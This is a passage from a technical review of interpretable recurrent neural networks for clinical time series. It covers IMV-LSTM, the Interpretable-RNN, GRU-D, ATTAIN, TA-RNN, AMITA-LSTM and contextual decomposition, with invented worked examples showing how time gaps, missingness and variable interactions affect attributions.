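Guo and colleagues found the mixture weights of individual examples hard to interpret, and computed one importance score per variable for the whole training set. For each training example, they multiplied a variable's mixture weight by the probability that the variable's own forecast gave to the true outcome. They rescaled each example's products to sum to one, then averaged them over the examples. The score is higher for variables whose forecasts turned out well, but it has no sign to show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction, and it describes the dataset rather than any one patient.

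### Forecasting tests and clinical uses

Guo and colleagues tested IMV-LSTM mainly on non-medical data, forecasting air pollution in Beijing, the output of an Italian solar plant and the temperature of a room. For air pollution, the typical error was 24.29 for IMV-Tensor and 24.47 for IMV-Full, against 25.28 for boosted decision trees and 31.12 for RETAIN. IMV-Tensor also had the lowest error on the other two datasets, so keeping other variables out of each variable's gates did not reduce accuracy in these tests.

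They then kept only the half of the variables with the highest importance scores and retrained the model. IMV-Tensor's error on air pollution stayed at 24.12, compared with 24.84 when they chose the variables by correlation with the target. RETAIN's error rose to 49.25 when they chose the variables by its own contribution scores. The importance scores can thus be used to choose useful variables for a new model, but this doesn't establish that they show what the first model used for a given prediction.

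Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, built artificial datasets with known influences between series. IMV-LSTM identified the right variables in most of them, but failed when one series acted as a switch. In that dataset, two of the four series copied the first series when its earlier value was above 0.5, and copied the last series otherwise. IMV-LSTM wrongly gave the most weight to the two series' own past. The mixture could represent this switch in principle, because the first series' score can determine how much weight is left for the last one, but training didn't find that solution.

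Heo, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained 26 IMV-LSTMs to predict kidney injury in patients on five drugs at six South Korean hospitals (*Time Series AI Model for Acute Kidney Injury Detection*). The mean AUC was 0.92. The highest attention scores, 0.41 each, went to lymphocytes in the last week before the injury and to calcium three weeks before it. The scores have no sign, so Heo and colleagues had to check the raw data to see that lymphocyte counts had fallen in the injured patients. They don't state which version of IMV-LSTM they used, so it isn't clear whether the lymphocyte score refers to a memory of lymphocytes alone.

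*L-VISP* (Floricel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a visual tool for cancer researchers, uses IMV-LSTM to explain another network. A bidirectional LSTM predicts how severe the symptoms of 937 head and neck cancer patients will be a year after treatment, and nine IMV-LSTMs, one per symptom, supply the importance scores. Floricel and colleagues describe IMV-LSTM as a model that "looks inside" the predicting network, but it is a separate network with its own weights. They also removed each target symptom from the IMV-LSTM's inputs to stop it from dominating the scores. Among other things, they wanted to know whether the predictor relies on past taste ratings or on other symptoms when it predicts taste, but an IMV-LSTM that never receives the taste ratings can't show this.

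### The Interpretable-RNN

Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021), in *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, went further and dropped attention altogether. Their Interpretable-RNN gives each variable a single number of memory and adds these numbers up at the end. It starts from a GRU and multiplies every weight matrix, entry by entry, by the identity matrix. Only the diagonal survives this mask, so a variable's gates and candidate depend only on its own value and its own previous state. With $\hat h_{t-1}$ for the previous state after the decay described below, the GRU's update for one variable is

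$$h_t=(1-z_t)\hat h_{t-1}+z_t\tilde h_t$$

The data have one row for each time at which anyone measured anything. A variable without a new measurement keeps its last value, and $\delta_t$ records how long ago that was. Between measurements, the state decays towards a baseline $\mu_t$ at a rate $\gamma_t$:

$$\mu_t=W_\mu x_t+b_\mu,\qquad \gamma_t=\max(0,W_\gamma\delta_t+b_\gamma),\qquad \hat h_t=\mu_t+(h_t-\mu_t)e^{-\gamma_t}$$

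The baseline can also be fixed at zero. The log-odds at time $t$ is a weighted sum over the variables $d$:

$$y_t=b_o+\sum_d w_o^d\,\hat h_t^d$$

The invented patient's creatinine was 109 after 1.5 hours in hospital and 131 after 9.5 hours. Suppose a nurse recorded only the heart rate at 5.5 hours. For simplicity, the baseline is zero, the update gate $z_t$ is always 0.5, the output weight is 2, and the candidate is 0.4 for a creatinine of 109 and 0.8 for 131. A four-hour-old value has lost half of its effect.

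| Time | Creatinine | State before decay | Decay factor | State after decay | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 h | 109, new | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| 5.5 h | 109, four hours old | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | +0.30 |
| 9.5 h | 131, new | 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.475 | 1 | 0.475 | +0.95 |

The three contributions belong to three different predictions, one at each time, so a reader shouldn't add them up. At 9.5 hours, creatinine's whole history contributes +0.95, and the equations have no rule for dividing this between the values 109 and 131. The division would be easy if the update gate were constant, but the gate depends on both the new value and the old state. A graph of a variable's contribution over time therefore shows how its total changed, not how much each measurement added to the last prediction. RETAIN's contributions, by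 contrast, have a separate term for each visit.

In return, the Interpretable-RNN's contributions can be a much better guide to how deleting a variable's results would change the prediction. If all its weights are diagonal and the rows stay the same, replacing the creatinine values changes only creatinine's term, and no attention weights shift to compensate. Rahman and colleagues fill in unmeasured variables with their averages. Suppose that this would give creatinine a contribution of +0.10 at 9.5 hours, because of the constants in the equations. Deleting the creatinine results would then lower the log-odds by exactly 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

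### How other variables get into a "univariate" contribution

Rahman and colleagues call $w_o^d\hat h_t^d$ the univariate contribution of variable $d$, but the mask keeps the variables separate only within the GRU. They write that the baseline and decay matrices $W_\mu$ and $W_\gamma$ "can also be constrained to be diagonal", but do not say whether these matrices were diagonal in the experiments.

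If $W_\mu$ is a full matrix, every variable's current value can move creatinine's baseline. If the heart rate at 5.5 hours raises that baseline from 0 to 0.2, creatinine's state becomes 0.2 + (0.30 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.25 and its contribution is +0.50 instead of +0.30. The change also stays in the memory, so at 9.5 hours the contribution is +1.05 instead of +0.95, even though creatinine has just been measured again. A full $W_\gamma$ has a similar effect, because the time since the last heart rate reading can then change how fast creatinine's state decays.

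Rahman and colleagues show that each hidden state correlates mainly with its own variable, whereas the states of GRU-D, a GRU with learned decay for missing values, correlate with many. They present this as evidence that the variables are kept separate, but a state that correlates strongly with creatinine could still be affected to a smaller degree by heart rate.

Even when every matrix is diagonal, the timing of one variable's measurements can affect another variable's memory. The network updated creatinine's memory at 5.5 hours only because someone measured the heart rate then, though the heart rate's value had no influence. Without that row, the state at 9.5 hours would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 and the contribution would be +1.00, not +0.95. Removing a variable can remove rows, so the exact deletion effect holds only if the empty rows stay in the data.

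The shock index, one of the inputs, is calculated from two others by dividing the heart rate by the systolic blood pressure. It had the second-highest importance of the 21 variables that Rahman and colleagues ranked, so the contribution labelled "heart rate" leaves out much of the heart rate's effect on the prediction. In their model, the heart rate's own contribution fades quickly while the shock index's fades slowly, so an old heart rate can continue to affect the prediction through the shock index.

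### Risk curves

Rahman and colleagues draw a risk curve for each variable to show what the model has learned overall. They average a variable's contributions over time for each patient, plot the averages against the variable's values and smooth the result. The curves look medically sensible. Risk rises with a fast heart rate, low systolic pressure, low hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), high lactate, and either a low or a high temperature.

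Such a curve only summarizes a variable's contribution, because two patients with a heart rate of 110 can have different contributions if their earlier heart rates differed. In an additive model without memory, the curve would give the contribution exactly. Each plotted contribution also includes the constant $b_o$, which belongs in the sum only once. With 21 variables and a constant of −0.1, the plotted values would therefore add up to 2 less than the true log-odds.

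Correlated variables are a more serious problem for the rankings. Hemoglobin, the pigment in red cells, ranked first in the Interpretable-RNN and hematocrit ranked tenth. In a boosted tree model trained on summaries of the same data, hematocrit ranked first and hemoglobin seventeenth. Rahman and colleagues take the similar top predictors as support for their model. That is fair if the two measurements are treated as one, but which of them ranks higher seems close to arbitrary.

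This also affects their suggestion that a user could reverse the sign of a variable's output weight if its curve contradicts medical knowledge. Additivity makes the edit easy, but if hemoglobin and hematocrit carry nearly the same information, an odd-looking weight on one may be offsetting the weight on the other, and reversing it could make the predictions worse.

### Accuracy against other recurrent networks

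Rahman and colleagues tested the model on two tasks. In the first, it used six hours of data to predict whether a patient would need treatment, such as drugs, fluids or a transfusion, for unstable blood pressure or circulation. The data came from eICU, a database of US intensive care units, and contained 32,896 unstable and 183,420 stable events. In the second, it used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which of 4,000 patients in the PhysioNet Challenge 2012 would die in hospital.

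| Model | AUC, intervention | AUC, death |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summaries | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Boosted trees on summaries | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| GRU, values only | 0.835 | 0.845 |
| GRU, values, missingness and elapsed times | 0.862 | 0.855 |
| GRU-D | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| RITS (a GRU-D extension that fills in missing values) | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| Interpretable-RNN | 0.862 | 0.846 |

On the intervention task, the Interpretable-RNN tied with the best other recurrent network and clearly beat logistic regression. Its lead over the GRU that received only values is harder to interpret, because the Interpretable-RNN also uses elapsed times. On PhysioNet 2012, the standard deviations over five training runs were between 0.003 and 0.014, and Rahman and colleagues report no difference among the models. They suggest that two days of sparse data contain too little information about the course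 of an illness for a recurrent network to use.

They conclude that the results "refute the myth" of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But they limited the hidden state of every recurrent baseline to the number of input variables, which is 39 for PhysioNet, to keep the numbers of parameters comparable. The limit is natural for the Interpretable-RNN, whose memory has one number per variable, but an ordinary GRU doesn't need it, and they didn't try wider ones. It doesn't equalise the parameters either. A full GRU of that width has 9,126 weights in its main matrices, and the mask leaves 234 of them. The experiment shows that an additive network can match full networks of the same width, which is impressive with so few weights, but not what a GRU of the best width would have scored.

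### What a model loses when variables can't interact

With diagonal weights and fixed rows, the Interpretable-RNN belongs to a general class that *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) describes for forecasting. The prediction is a constant plus one function of each variable's history:

$$y=b+\sum_d F_d(\text{history of variable }d)$$

Each $F_d$ can be as complicated as the designer likes, but a change in one variable's history must shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other variables are doing. Medicine often doesn't work like that. A fast heart rate with normal blood pressure may come from pain or fever, while the same heart rate with low pressure suggests shock. Take these invented log-odds for needing an intervention:

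| | Normal heart rate | Fast heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Low pressure | −2.0 | +1.0 |

An additive model that gets the other three cells right must give the patient with both signs a log-odds of −3.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = −1.5, which is a risk of 18% when the correct figure is 73%. Training would spread the error over all four cells, making the prediction better for this patient and worse for the others. The contributions would still sum exactly to the model's output.

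The shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, solves the problem in this case, and its high rank suggests that the model needed it. But doctors already knew that this ratio matters. The 39 variables form 741 possible pairs, and most of them have no established formula.

An additive model sometimes can't even put records on the correct side of a threshold. Suppose it should flag records that list either atrial fibrillation or apixaban, but not both. The diagnosis adds $b$ to the total if present and $a$ if absent, the drug adds $d$ if present and $c$ if absent, and the model flags a record if the total exceeds $\tau$. Records with neither or both must not be flagged, so $a+c<\tau$ and $b+d<\tau$, which together give $a+b+c+d<2\tau$. Records with only one must be flagged, so $b+c>\tau$ and $a+d>\tau$, which give the contradictory result $a+b+c+d>2\tau$. *Graph Mixing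 Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to prove that grouping variables lets a model represent functions that a purely additive one cannot.

### Additive models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish recurrent networks with separate compartments, but the compartments don't always correspond to variables. *ParaRNN* (2026) builds its hidden state from several small recurrent networks that don't exchange information, and presents this design as both faster and more interpretable. The designer chooses the number of small networks independently of the number of variables. A reader can distinguish how each small network behaves over time, but none is assigned to a particular variable such as creatinine.

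Some newer additive models for blood tests do without recurrence. Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues (2025), in *SuperMAN*, treat the results of each test as a chain of dated measurements. In the simplest version, with one test and one value per measurement, the test's contribution is

$$\sum_j\sum_w \rho(t_w-t_j)\,\psi(x_w)$$

where $\psi$ is a learned function of a result and $\rho$ a learned function of the time between two measurements. Each result $x_w$ appears only inside its own $\psi$, so a reader can group the terms by result and split the prediction by measurement as well as by test, which the Interpretable-RNN doesn't allow. The published formula groups the terms by $j$ instead. What it calls the contribution of one measurement therefore includes the values of the others.

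SuperMAN also lets the designer group several tests. A network can then combine the grouped tests in any way, including by the mismatch rule above, but the model gives only one contribution for the whole group. The designer has to decide in advance which interactions matter enough to give up the tests' separate contributions.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. SuperMAN predicted Crohn's disease from Danish blood tests about as well as GRU-D, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.839 and 0.834. For predicting intensive care stays of more than 72 hours, the figures were 0.974 and 0.959, but about 93% of the patients stayed that long, so random guessing would score about 0.93. For predicting deaths in PhysioNet 2012, the closely related model in *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* had an AUC of 0.766, compared with 0.672 for GRU-D. Rahman and colleagues got 0.849 from GRU-D and 0.834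 from logistic regression on data from the same challenge. The two studies used different sets of patients (11,988 in one and 4,000 in the other) and different splits, but GRU-D's scores differ by 0.18, which makes it hard to judge how good the additive model's 0.766 is.

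## How unequal time gaps enter the explanation

The invented patient's check-up and hospital stay were almost twenty months apart, and the clinic visit came two weeks after the stay. An ordinary recurrent network treats each gap as one step. Several designs also give the network the elapsed time, which usually improves its predictions a little but makes them harder to explain. A list of contributions has entries for hypertension and creatinine but none for "twenty months", and in most designs the score of some other input includes the effect of time.

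### Time in the attention weights

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues attach a timestamp to each visit's embedding before RETAIN's two recurrent networks read it, but leave the timestamp out of the weighted sum. Time can therefore change the weights $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, but has no contribution of its own. Adding timestamps raised the AUC by 0.003, less than the standard deviation of RETAIN's AUC (about 0.008).

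Suppose a hospital stay two weeks ago has a visit weight of 0.5, and atrial fibrillation contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.40. If the same stay was two years ago, the visit weight might be 0.2 and the contribution 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.16. The date accounts for the whole difference of 0.24, but the reader sees only "atrial fibrillation, +0.16". The contributions still add up exactly to the log-odds. To find the effect of the date, the reader has to change it and run the model again, which the RetainEX software allows.

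Fiorini, Hajati and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting diabetes second-line therapy initiation in the Australian population*, gave the gaps their own part of the attention layer. Their model, Tangle, uses health insurance claims to predict whether someone who takes metformin for diabetes will need another drug. One LSTM reads the claims and another reads the numbers of days between them. A layer turns each LSTM's output at claim $t$ into a vector, and the model mixes the two vectors before computing the attention:

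$$v_t=\lambda\,u_t^{\text{claims}}+(1-\lambda)\,u_t^{\text{gaps}}$$

Training sets $\lambda$ to a single value for all patients. The meaning of that value depends on the size of the two vectors, so $\lambda$ does not directly measure how much time matters for a given patient. If $u_t^{\text{gaps}}$ is close to zero, the gaps have almost no effect even when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

In tests on 11,744 patients, Tangle had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for ordinary attention and 0.84 for an LSTM without attention. Tangle also replaces the single attention weight per claim with a vector of weights, so its gain over ordinary attention may not come only from using the time gaps. The highest weights mostly fell on the last 13 claims, which covered a median of 78 days. A claim's weight doesn't show whether the claim ranked high because of its content or its date.

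### Decay of the memory

Another approach is to let the memory fade during a gap. In T-LSTM (time-aware LSTM), a learned layer splits the old cell into a "short-term" part and a remainder, and only the short-term part fades. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *ATTAIN*, give the update, and Cissoko (2024), in *Adaptive Time-Aware LSTM for Predicting and Interpreting ICU Patient Trajectories*, the formula for the short-term part:

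$$
\begin{aligned}
c^S_{t-1}&=\tanh(W_s c_{t-1}+b_s),\qquad c^L_{t-1}=c_{t-1}-c^S_{t-1}\\
c_t&=f_t\odot\left(c^L_{t-1}+g(\Delta_t)\,c^S_{t-1}\right)+i_t\odot\tilde c_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the time since the previous event. For long gaps, a common choice of decay is $g(\Delta)=1/\ln(e+\Delta)$, with these values when $\Delta$ is in days:

| Gap | Decay factor |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 1.00 |
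| 7 days | 0.44 |
| 14 days (hospital stay to clinic) | 0.36 |
| 365 days | 0.17 |
| 602 days (check-up to hospital stay) | 0.16 |

If a cell entry is 1.0 and its short-term part is 0.6, a one-week gap multiplies the short-term part by 0.44 and a one-year gap multiplies it by 0.17. The remaining 0.4 doesn't change, so before the forget gate acts on it, the entry is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.66 after a week and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.50 after a year.

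Most of the fading happens in the first week, and the difference between one year and twenty months is negligible. The result also depends on the unit of time, because a week entered as 168 hours gives 0.19 instead of 0.44. Splitting a gap changes the result too, since two one-week gaps multiply to 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19, while one two-week gap gives 0.36. If the whole memory were short-term, an uneventful visit halfway through the two weeks would by itself make the model forget more.

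T-LSTM applies its decay to a cell in which all the inputs are already mixed, so the contribution of each input can't be read from the model. The equations also don't guarantee that the "short-term" part of the cell holds recent events. Zhang and colleagues point out that T-LSTM can't show how important each past event is.

StageNet, another LSTM for patient records, also feeds the time between visits into its cell. It uses changes in the cell's memory to estimate when a patient enters a new stage of disease, and a convolutional layer then adapts the prediction to that stage. The output can show when the estimated stage changed, but it doesn't separate the effect of the time gap from the effect of the medical codes.

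GRU-D gives every variable its own decay. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, designed it for measurements that are often missing. With $\delta_t$ for the times since each variable's last measurement, the decay factors are

$$\gamma_t=\exp\left(-\max(0,\,W_\gamma\delta_t+b_\gamma)\right)$$

The model uses this formula twice, with different learned parameters. For a variable $d$ without a new measurement, it moves the last value $x^d_{\text{last}}$ towards the average $\bar x^d$. It also shrinks the hidden state:

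$$\hat x_t^d=\gamma_{x,t}^d\,x^d_{\text{last}}+(1-\gamma_{x,t}^d)\,\bar x^d,\qquad \hat h_{t-1}=\gamma_{h,t}\odot h_{t-1}$$

If the last creatinine was 131, the average is 90 and the decay factor is 0.5, the network receives 110.5, a value that was never measured. The score for creatinine at that step therefore applies to a blend of the last result, the average and the elapsed time.

GRU-D lets a reader see part of the effect of time. In the input decay, $W_\gamma$ is diagonal, so each variable has its own decay curve. Che and colleagues plotted these curves for a model that predicts death in intensive care. Most were almost flat, but those for weight, arterial pH, temperature and breathing rate fell quickly. But each curve applies to all patients and doesn't show how much the age of one result changed one prediction. The hidden-state decay is harder to read because its matrix is full, so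 the time since the last heart rate measurement can shrink any part of the hidden state. In the Interpretable-RNN, the decay changes a variable's contribution directly.

### Attention that combines content and elapsed time

ATTAIN replaces the previous cell in an LSTM with a weighted sum of several past cells:

$$C_{t-1}=\sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\;g(\Delta_{t,i})\;c_i$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ depends on the measurements at events $t$ and $i$, and $g$ depends on the time between them. Suppose an event two hours ago has an attention weight of 0.3 and an event a day ago has 0.6. With the logarithmic decay and time in hours, the decay factors are 0.64 and 0.30, so the combined weights are 0.19 and 0.18, slightly lower for the older event even though its attention weight is twice as large.

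ATTAIN shows the effect of time as a separate factor, unlike the other designs here. But the combined weight isn't a contribution to the log-odds, because it applies to a cell $c_i$ that already contains earlier events, and the result still passes through the forget gate. ATTAIN also has no weights for individual variables, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

They tested the model on septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure during an infection, using 2,100 hospital visits. They also trained each version without the decay, so that only the use of time differed:

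| Past events in the sum | AUC without decay | AUC with decay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.748 | 0.782 |
| Last 24 | 0.763 | 0.804 |
| A learned number | 0.755 | 0.811 |

T-LSTM had an AUC of 0.745 and RETAIN had 0.732. The comparison within each row is good evidence that elapsed time helps with this task, but the AUCs may not carry over to an ordinary hospital because 1,869 of the 2,100 visits included septic shock.

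The evidence for the explanations comes from one patient, who was in shock at events 11 and 12. Zhang and colleagues expected a good model to give event 11 a high weight when predicting event 12, and otherwise to highlight the same earlier events for both predictions. ATTAIN did so and RETAIN did not. The version of ATTAIN without decay highlighted consistent earlier events but not event 11. The decay favours the latest event by construction, so ATTAIN's high weight on event 11 is unsurprising. The example doesn't show that the prediction would have changed without the highlighted events.

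TA-RNN puts time into the inputs themselves. Al Olaimat and Bozdag (2024), in *TA-RNN*, turn the gap before each visit into a vector of sines and cosines and add it to the visit's features. For a gap $e$, a longest gap $M$ and $d$ coordinates, entry $i$ of this vector is

$$\mathrm{TE}(e,i)=\begin{cases}\sin\left(e/M^{2i/d}\right) & i\text{ even}\\ \cos\left(e/M^{2i/d}\right) & i\text{ odd}\end{cases}$$

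A recurrent network takes the sums $z_j=x_j+\mathrm{TE}(e_j)$ as input and computes visit weights $\alpha_j$ and feature weights $\beta_j$. The weighted sum $\sum_j\alpha_j\beta_j\odot z_j$ resembles RETAIN's, but the vector that the weights multiply now includes time.

Take a memory test score of 0.30 after rescaling, in a model with 20 features and a longest gap of three years. The amount the network adds to the score depends on the column in which the designer happened to put it:

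| | First visit (gap 0) | Visit after a one-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Score in column 1 | 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 | 0.30 + 0.62 = 0.92 |
| Score in column 2 | 0.30 + 0.00 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02 |

The patient's score hasn't changed, but the input falls in one column and rises in the other. Training can compensate for such shifts, so they don't necessarily harm the predictions, but a feature's weight then applies to the feature and the gap together. The published explanations show only the products of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are always positive and leave out the feature's value. The weighted sum then passes through a nonlinear network, so even products that included the value wouldn't add up to the log-odds.

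Al Olaimat and Bozdag predicted Alzheimer's disease in 1,169 patients with mild cognitive impairment. Adding the time vector raised the F2 score, which penalises missed cases more than false alarms, by 0.007 to 0.015, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. For predicting death in MIMIC-III, TA-RNN had an AUC of 0.733 and RETAIN 0.731. About 70% of those patients had only two visits, so a model of unequal gaps had little data to learn from.

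*TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, March 2026) extends this design by representing each diagnosis as a fixed vector derived from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and adding a transformer-style attention layer. On MIMIC-III, its AUC for predicting death was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for TA-RNN. Without the time vector, the AUC was 0.80, a difference no larger than the standard deviation of 0.02 across five random seeds. Removing the medical vectors reduced the AUC to 0.75, so they contributed more than the time vector.

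The paper is inconsistent about whether the weights multiply a vector that includes the time gap. In the equations, the weighted sum uses the visit's vector without time, as in RETAIN. In the pseudocode, the time vector overwrites the visit's vector before the sum, as in TA-RNN.

The explanation uses neither version. Jafari and colleagues score disease $d$ at visit $t$ as

$$C_d(t)=\alpha_t\,\lVert \mathbf e_d\rVert$$

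where $\lVert\mathbf e_d\rVert$ is the length of the disease's fixed vector. Training on patients never changes this length. If the vector for hypertension has length 12 and the one for sepsis has length 10, hypertension outranks sepsis in every visit that contains both, whatever the model predicts. The score is also always positive.

Jafari and colleagues plot $C_d(t)$ over time and classify diseases as worsening, stable or resolving. Since the length is constant, only $\alpha_t$ can make the curve rise or fall across the visits that record a disease. Two diseases recorded at the same visits must therefore have curves of the same shape. A disease may be classified as worsening only because the attention weights grow across the visits that record it. Those weights depend partly on the gaps between visits, so the apparent course of the disease includes an effect of time.

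### When ordering the test is the signal

Gaps are also informative because doctors decide when to measure. *Learning Deep Representations from Clinical Data for Chronic Kidney Disease* (2018) notes that few laboratory tests may mean that a patient is well, while frequent tests may mean that a doctor is worried. This is called informative missingness, because whether a value is present helps to predict the outcome. In MIMIC-III, Che and colleagues found that a variable's missing rate correlated with death and diagnoses, usually more strongly for variables that staff measured often.

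A contribution that seems to belong to a value may therefore belong to the decision to measure it. Suppose a model receives banded results as codes, and creatinine can change the log-odds as follows:

| Creatinine in the record | Contribution |
|---|---|
| No test | 0 |
| Normal result | +0.5 |
| High result | +0.8 |

For a patient with a high creatinine result, the explanation shows "creatinine, high: +0.8". A normal result would have added 0.5, so only 0.3 comes from the value being high. The other 0.5 comes from someone having ordered the test. Deleting the code removes the full 0.8, while replacing it with a normal result removes only 0.3.

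Filling in missing numbers with the average avoids this particular confusion, because an absent test and an average result then look the same. It also discards useful information. Che and colleagues compared GRUs with different inputs for predicting deaths among 19,714 MIMIC-III admissions:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| GRU, missing values replaced by averages | 0.825 |
| GRU with elapsed times | 0.827 |
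| GRU with markers for measured values | 0.837 |
| GRU with both | 0.838 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 |

The markers, which use ones and zeros to record whether each variable was measured, helped more than the elapsed times. GRU-D uses both and adds decay. Its advantage doesn't seem to hold everywhere, since Rahman and colleagues found that a GRU with both inputs performed slightly better than GRU-D on PhysioNet 2012.

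Che and colleagues also removed values from recordings of hand gestures. They made four versions of the data, varying how strongly missingness correlated with the type of gesture. The GRU with markers and elapsed times did well when the correlation was strong but failed when it was weak. GRU-D did well on all four versions. A model can pick up a false signal from missingness if its design makes that too easy.

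Separate markers are needed to distinguish the effect of a value from the effect of its having been measured, but they aren't enough. Each gate in GRU-D gives the values, the markers and the previous state their own weights, then adds the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. After that, the contributions of creatinine's value and of its having been measured are no longer separate. An attribution method applied to the trained network could score the two inputs separately, but the measurement also affects $\hat x_t$ and the decay of the hidden state.

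An additive design can more cleanly separate the fact that a test was done from its result. If RETAIN received "creatinine measured" and the creatinine value as two entries, each would have its own column in the embedding matrix and its own contribution. For this split to make sense, the value would have to be coded so that a normal result is zero. Both entries would still influence the attention weights, so the separation would hold for their contributions but not for the effects of deleting them.

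### Measurement frequency in AMITA-LSTM

Cissoko built the frequency of measurement into the memory. AMITA-LSTM (adaptive multi-way interpretable time-aware LSTM) keeps a separate row of memory for each variable, as IMV-LSTM does. For each row it computes a factor $q$, between 0 and 1, from the variable's measurement frequency and its previous state. The new forget gate combines this factor with the time decay:

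$$f_t^{\text{new}}=f_t\odot g(\Delta_t)+(1-f_t)\odot q_t$$

Suppose the ordinary forget gate is 0.8 and the last creatinine result is a week old, so the decay is 0.44. If $q$ is 0.3, the new gate is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41. If a different testing frequency makes $q$ 0.9, the new gate is 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53. The model can therefore hold different creatinine memories for two patients with the same creatinine results because their doctors tested them at different rates.

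Cissoko also uses T-LSTM's short-term memory, but the printed equations add the discounted short-term part twice. For the earlier cell entry of 1.0 with a short-term part of 0.6, a discount factor of 0.5 gives 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0, the same as before the gap. A factor above 0.5 makes the memory larger than it was. If the code follows these equations, the decay factor can't be read as the share of memory that survives.

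AMITA predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of 53,103 MIMIC-III stays with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for ATTAIN, 0.88 for T-LSTM and 0.87 for RETAIN. With 48 hours of data, AMITA and a much simpler LSTM with elapsed times both had an AUC of 0.93, but AMITA had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.78 against 0.72). On 190,935 eICU stays, AMITA's AUC was 0.92 with 24 hours of data and 0.93 with 48.

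The explanation comes from mixture attention, the method in IMV-LSTM that weights time points within each variable and then the variables. Cissoko ranks the variables using these weights and their measurement frequencies. Showing the frequencies helps readers notice when a highly ranked test was also a frequent one. But the frequency has already influenced the memory from which the model computes the attention weight. If lactate ranks first, a reader still can't tell from the two numbers whether its values were alarming or a worried doctor kept ordering the test.

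## Attributing the output of an ordinary LSTM after training

The designs so far all change the network before training. A hospital that has already trained an ordinary LSTM needs a method that can explain the trained network's output. Some methods follow the LSTM's equations step by step, while others change the inputs and run the network again.

### The cell state as a sum over visits

The LSTM's cell, written out earlier, is a sum with one term per visit: the visit's addition $i_t\odot\tilde c_t$ times all the later forget gates. Take one entry of the cell for the invented patient, with forget gates of 0.9 at the second visit and 0.5 at the third:

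| Visit | Addition | Later forget gates | Left after the third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up | 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Hospital stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Clinic | −0.2 | none | −0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.50 |

These numbers don't yet explain the prediction, because the check-up may have affected the forget gate of 0.5 at the third visit. If that gate were 0.8 without the check-up, deleting the check-up would leave 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.20, so the entry would fall by 0.30, not 0.45. The LSTM also passes the cell through $\tanh$, which doesn't preserve sums.

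### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed a way to carry such a split through the gates and the $\tanh$. They designed it for words in a sentence, but it works the same way for visits. The user chooses a visit or a run of consecutive visits, and the method divides every state into a relevant part and a rest:

$$c_t=c_t^{\text{rel}}+c_t^{\text{rest}},\qquad h_t=h_t^{\text{rel}}+h_t^{\text{rest}}$$

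Both parts start at zero. At each step, the method first divides the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate between the new visit, the relevant memory, the remaining memory and the bias. Since the network squeezes the sum of these four terms through $\sigma$ or $\tanh$, the division needs a rule. Murdoch and colleagues add the terms in every possible order, record how much each one changes the result when it joins, and take the average. For two terms inside a $\tanh$, the share of the first is

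$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(y_1)+\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\right]$$

Under this rule, if either of two codes alone would push a candidate to 0.76, and both together would push it to 0.96, each code gets ½ × (0.76 + 0.20) = 0.48. The rule always adds the bias first, because that worked better in tests.

The next step multiplies the divided gate by the divided cell. Suppose a forget gate of 0.8 consists of 0.5 from the bias, 0.2 from the chosen visits and 0.1 from other visits, and the old cell entry of 1.0 consists of 0.6 relevant and 0.4 rest:

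| Part of the gate | × relevant memory (0.6) | × rest of the memory (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, 0.5 | 0.30, relevant | 0.20, rest |
| Chosen visits, 0.2 | 0.12, relevant | 0.08, rest |
| Other visits, 0.1 | 0.06, rest | 0.04, rest |

The relevant part of the product is 0.42 and the rest is 0.38. Products that mix chosen and other visits count as rest. The same rule applies to the input gate and the candidate. If $f_t^{\text{rel}}$, $i_t^{\text{rel}}$ and $\tilde c_t^{\,\text{rel}}$ are the shares of the chosen visits plus the bias, then

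$$c_t^{\text{rel}}=f_t^{\text{rel}}\odot c_{t-1}^{\text{rel}}+i_t^{\text{rel}}\odot\tilde c_t^{\,\text{rel}}-L(b_i)\odot L(b_c),\qquad h_t^{\text{rel}}=o_t\odot L(c_t^{\text{rel}})$$

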